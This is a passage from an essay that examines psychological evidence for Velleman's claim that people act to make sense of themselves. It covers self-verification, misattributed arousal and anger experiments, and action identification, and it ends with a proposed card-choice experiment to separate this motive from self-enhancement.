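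Swann's suggestion wouldn't harm Velleman's theory much, because most everyday actions depend on things people are sure of, such as that they want butter or are on their way to work. But psychologists proposed it to explain why a result kept failing to appear, and one study of people who were sure of their views of themselves is little evidence compared with those failures. Velleman himself doesn't think this research clearly demonstrates the motive.

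#### Choosing people who agree

In his research on what he calls self-verification, Swann found that people tend to look for, believe and remember what confirms their view of themselves, even if that view is negative. They tend to choose partners who see them as they see themselves. When someone seems to see them differently, they try to change that person's mind, even if their own view is less flattering.

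Some of these findings can be explained without a special motive. A man who has lost nearly every game of chess he has played ought to doubt a stranger who tells him he has a gift for it, because he has much better evidence than the stranger does. He would be just as right to doubt a stranger who said that Paris was in Spain. So when people believe unflattering remarks that fit what they already think, they may only be weighing evidence.

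Choosing a partner is different, because evidence alone doesn't make anyone prefer one partner to another. A woman who thinks she is dull might leave an admirer because his view of her makes it harder for her to understand herself. But she might also leave out of ordinary prudence, because she expects him to find out that she is dull and leave her, and she wants to avoid that disappointment.

Velleman also notes that these findings don't quite match Lecky's prediction. Lecky expected a bad speller to spell badly in order to be true to himself, not just to choose friends who thought he couldn't spell. Swann's closest finding is that people act in ways designed to correct someone's good opinion of them. A man who considers himself unsociable and is curt with a friendly stranger is behaving as he thinks he is, but he may be doing it to correct the stranger's impression of him.

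### Emotions people think they have

Traits make poor test cases because most of them are good or bad to have. If a person is told that he has a bad trait, his wish to understand himself conflicts with his wish to think well of himself, and the second may be stronger even if the first is real. Velleman therefore puts more weight on emotions, which people are often neither proud nor ashamed of having.

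In a 1962 experiment, Stanley Schachter and Jerome Singer told volunteers that the study tested how a vitamin affected vision. They injected two thirds of them with adrenaline and the rest with salt water, but told everyone that the injection was the vitamin. They warned some of those who got adrenaline to expect trembling hands and a racing heart. Each volunteer then did another activity with a man who posed as a fellow volunteer but worked for the experimenters. This man gradually became either angry or silly.

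The people who received adrenaline without a warning were much more likely to join in. Schachter and Singer thought that these people noticed their racing hearts, attributed them to anger or high spirits, depending on what the other man was doing, and then acted out that emotion. The people who had been warned already knew why their hearts were racing.

Critics have repeatedly attacked the experiment's methods, and Velleman doesn't rest his case on it. Daryl Bem also noticed that in experiments like this one, the injection often affects what people do more than what emotion they report. If people acted angrily because they believed they were angry, one would expect the injection to affect the belief more. Bem concluded that they acted first and inferred the emotion from their behaviour.

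Velleman answers that people may have pictured the emotion without naming it, and so were quicker to act on it than to report it. He adds that even if Bem is right about the order, they may have acted angrily *so that* they could explain their racing hearts by anger. This is possible, but it means he would count the experiment as support whether the belief came before the behaviour or after it.

The behaviour has a simpler explanation. As Velleman notes, Schachter's theory implies that someone who is aroused and believes he is angry really is angry. If so, his belief makes him angry and his anger makes him act angrily, so he doesn't need a further wish to act in line with his belief.

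#### Anger after exercise

In 1974, Dolf Zillmann, Rolland Johnson and Kenneth Day arranged for someone to provoke volunteers, who then exercised vigorously. Some volunteers could retaliate soon afterwards, and others had to wait longer. Those who waited longer retaliated more.

This result may seem surprising, since exercise excites people most just after they stop. Zillmann's explanation was that the first group knew the exercise had excited them, while the second group thought its effect had worn off and attributed their remaining excitement to anger.

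Joanne Cantor, Zillmann and Jennings Bryant tested this explanation a year later. By measuring how excited people were at intervals after exercise, and asking them whether they still felt its effects, they found three phases:

1. The exercise still excited people, and they knew it.
2. It still excited them, but they thought the effect had gone.
3. The effect really had gone.

The researchers then showed erotic material to a third of the people in each phase. Those who saw it in the second phase reported more arousal than the others. People in the first phase were also still excited from the exercise, but they reported no more arousal than people in the third. So their reports depended on how they interpreted their excitement, and not only on how excited they were.

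This also helps to answer the worry that the volunteers in the first experiment who could retaliate straight after exercising were just tired. It takes no effort to say how aroused one is, and the delay made a difference in the second experiment too. But the second experiment measured only what people said they felt, so the claim that they *act* on what they think they feel rests on the first.

In a 1974 study, Leonard Berkowitz and Charles Turner varied how angry people thought they were with a particular person, then let them punish him. People who thought they were angrier punished him more severely, but they didn't treat a third person any worse. If the experiment had simply made them more excitable, one would expect them to have treated the third person worse too.

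Both Zillmann and Berkowitz connected their findings with self-control. Zillmann thought that people share their basic emotional reactions with other animals but can strengthen, suppress or redirect them by interpreting them. Berkowitz distinguished impulsive aggression, which a situation triggers automatically, from purposive aggression, which depends on what the person thinks he feels and who he thinks caused it. This is close to Velleman's distinction between mere behaviour and full action, though the two psychologists reached it through experiments and weren't defending a theory of agency. Berkowitz wrote that people want their actions to be "in accord with our emotions, as we understand them".

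These experiments are Velleman's best experimental evidence. As he says, nobody is likely to punish a stranger harder in order to think of himself as an angry person. But ruling out self-enhancement doesn't establish a wish for self-understanding, because at least one other explanation is possible. A man who notices that his heart is still pounding ten minutes after an insult may conclude that the insult was a bad one, and punish the person who insulted him more because he thinks the insult deserves it. This would also explain why he leaves alone the third person, who hasn't insulted him. On this account, his view of his own anger affects how he acts by changing his view of the insult, and he needs no wish to make sense to himself.

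Psychologists could check this by asking people to rate how serious the insult was. If those who thought they were angrier retaliated more but did not rate the insult as more serious, this explanation would fail and Velleman's would gain support.

### Doing what one thinks one is doing

Someone who thinks he is angry still has to think of something to do about it. Daniel Wegner, Robin Vallacher and their colleagues studied this step in 1986. They had people do a clerical task in a sham experiment, then fill in a questionnaire about how well various descriptions fitted what they had just done. Some descriptions were mechanical, such as "making marks on paper", and others put the activity in a wider setting, such as "participating in an experiment".

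The last seven items suggested unselfish purposes to some people, such as helping people study psychology, and selfish purposes to others, such as earning extra credit. The experimenters then left the room, and the person who organised the volunteers came in and asked them which future studies they would prefer to join. He described one of them in terms of helping others and another in terms of getting ahead.

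People who had thought of the task in mechanical terms were more likely to accept the suggested purpose and to prefer a future study with a similar purpose. Those who accepted that they had been helping, or getting ahead, wanted to do more of the same. Since the effect was equally strong for selfish descriptions, Velleman can fairly say that it isn't just due to flattery.

Wegner and Vallacher drew two principles from this and related experiments. The first is that people do what they think they are doing, and the second is that they look for the most comprehensive description of their behaviour they can find, which Wegner and Vallacher call a "search for meaning in action". Velleman needs both, because the first corresponds to carrying out an intention, which on his view is a belief that makes itself true, and the second corresponds to finding a reason, since a comprehensive description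 usually mentions the motive that explains the action.

The experiment supports the second principle in one respect. If people want a fuller description of what they are doing, those whose only description is "making marks on paper" should be the quickest to accept one, and they were. But they may also have been easier to persuade just because they had no view about the purpose of the task. Similarly, someone who has never thought about which toothpaste is best may accept the first recommendation he hears, without having wanted to know.

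It is also unclear how much the experiment shows about action, because the volunteers only said which study they would prefer. Someone who has just read seven phrases about helping people may tick the box that mentions helping on the next form because helping comes to mind more easily. Thinking of an act can also lead people to do it without any wish to understand it, as when reading about yawning makes them yawn.

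### Self-fulfilment without the motive

Velleman drew two tentative conclusions from this research: that people tend to act in accordance with the motives and traits they think they have, and that the findings are consistent with the idea that they do so because they want to be able to explain and predict their own behavior. The first conclusion could be true without the second, since people's beliefs about themselves would often be self-fulfilling even if they had no interest in understanding themselves.

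A woman who comes to believe that she is a good cook might try more difficult recipes because she expects to succeed. When a sauce separates, she starts again instead of giving up, and so she becomes a better cook. Her desire for good food and her belief that she can make it are enough to explain her persistence. The second graders who heard they were good at arithmetic may have kept trying for the same reason.

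Other people's behaviour has a similar effect. Once the woman's friends hear that she cooks, they ask her to make dinner, give her cookery books and are disappointed if she serves toast. Psychologists have found that other people's expectations can influence how a person behaves in some situations. A teacher who keeps telling a class that it is tidy may also treat the children as tidy, for example by trusting them with the paints.

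A belief about oneself can also settle what one wants. Suppose the woman has a free Sunday and no strong preference between cooking and gardening. When she asks herself what she wants to do, she remembers that she is a keen cook and answers "cook". She may not have had that preference before she answered. But after answering, she thinks about what to make, buys some fish and starts to look forward to eating it, and by the afternoon she does prefer cooking. Wegner's volunteers may have formed their preferences about future studies in the same way, with the questionnaire supplying the answer.

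A belief about oneself can even come true against one's wishes, as the insomniac's belief that he would lie awake did.

Velleman might answer that any mind that makes its expectations come true, as his robot does, has the motive, whatever the mechanism. But the robot also searches for the action it can best explain. The woman's persistence, her friends' expectations and her answer about Sunday involve no such search, and they would make her self-conception come true just as readily if it made no sense to her.

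Velleman needs evidence that people act on a description *because* it makes an action intelligible, and that they hold back when they can't find one that does. Showing that a description affects behaviour isn't enough, and in most of these experiments nobody tried to separate this motive from other ways a description could have an effect. The few results that favour his view are the findings about anger, the effect of Kraut's unflattering label, the link Eisenberg's group found with the wish for consistency, and the readiness of Wegner's volunteers to accept a fuller description. Each has another plausible explanation, but no single alternative explains them all. Self-enhancement doesn't explain the findings about anger, for example, and a stronger belief in one's own ability doesn't explain why people who heard they were mean gave less.

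These results may not be reliable. Velleman describes them without giving sample sizes, and most come from the same period as the small dissonance experiments that had once looked secure. The best of the studies he describes are worth repeating on a large scale, as was done with the essay-writing experiment.

### An experiment that would separate the motives

A better test would use an action that is neither good nor bad, and would independently vary whether a description explains the action and whether it flatters the person.

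Suppose volunteers sit alone at a computer and draw cards from two decks that pay the same. After 21 draws, everyone must have used one deck more than the other, and the program tells them which. They have also filled in a questionnaire about their habits. The program tells half of them that they are steadfast and the other half that they are set in their ways, a less flattering name for much the same trait. Within each half, some read that people with this trait tend to stay with one deck, and the others read that the trait has nothing to do with how people choose cards. Everyone then draws another 21 cards, knowing that nobody can connect the results with them.

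The researchers would then compare people who read that the trait explains their choices with people who read about the same trait without that explanation. The two motives would lead to different results in the unflattering version.

| What the volunteer reads | If people want to understand themselves | If people want to think well of themselves |
|---|---|---|
| "You are steadfast, and this is why you favour one deck" | They use that deck more | They use that deck more |
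| "You are set in your ways, and this is why you favour one deck" | They use that deck more | They use that deck less |

Because both groups in each comparison read the same trait, any effect of the compliment or insult itself should be the same in both. This deals with the problem in Kraut's study. The decks pay the same, so the explanation doesn't give anyone a reason to think one is better. Nobody is watching, so participants should have little reason to try to live up to what others expect.

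Telling someone that people like him stay with one deck may work as a suggestion, whether or not it explains anything. The researchers should therefore include a fifth group, who read only that the program predicts they will keep favouring the same deck. If these people stay with it as often as those who have an explanation, the expectation alone accounts for the effect. That would fit the 1989 theory that people are inclined to do what they expect to do, but it would not support the idea that they prefer what they can explain.

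By the same calculation as for the dissonance experiments, the researchers would need about 430 people for the five groups, and perhaps many more, since Velleman doesn't claim that the motive is strong. They should also publish their predictions beforehand. If the explanation led people who read that they were set in their ways to use their favoured deck more, self-enhancement could not account for it. If it led them to use the deck less, self-enhancement would have outweighed Velleman's motive, even though almost nothing else opposed that motive in this choice. If the explanation made no difference, the two motives might have cancelled out, or neither might have had any effect. To tell these apart, the researchers could repeat the test with a trait that people consider neither good nor bad. Only the wish to understand oneself should then make the explanation affect people's choices.
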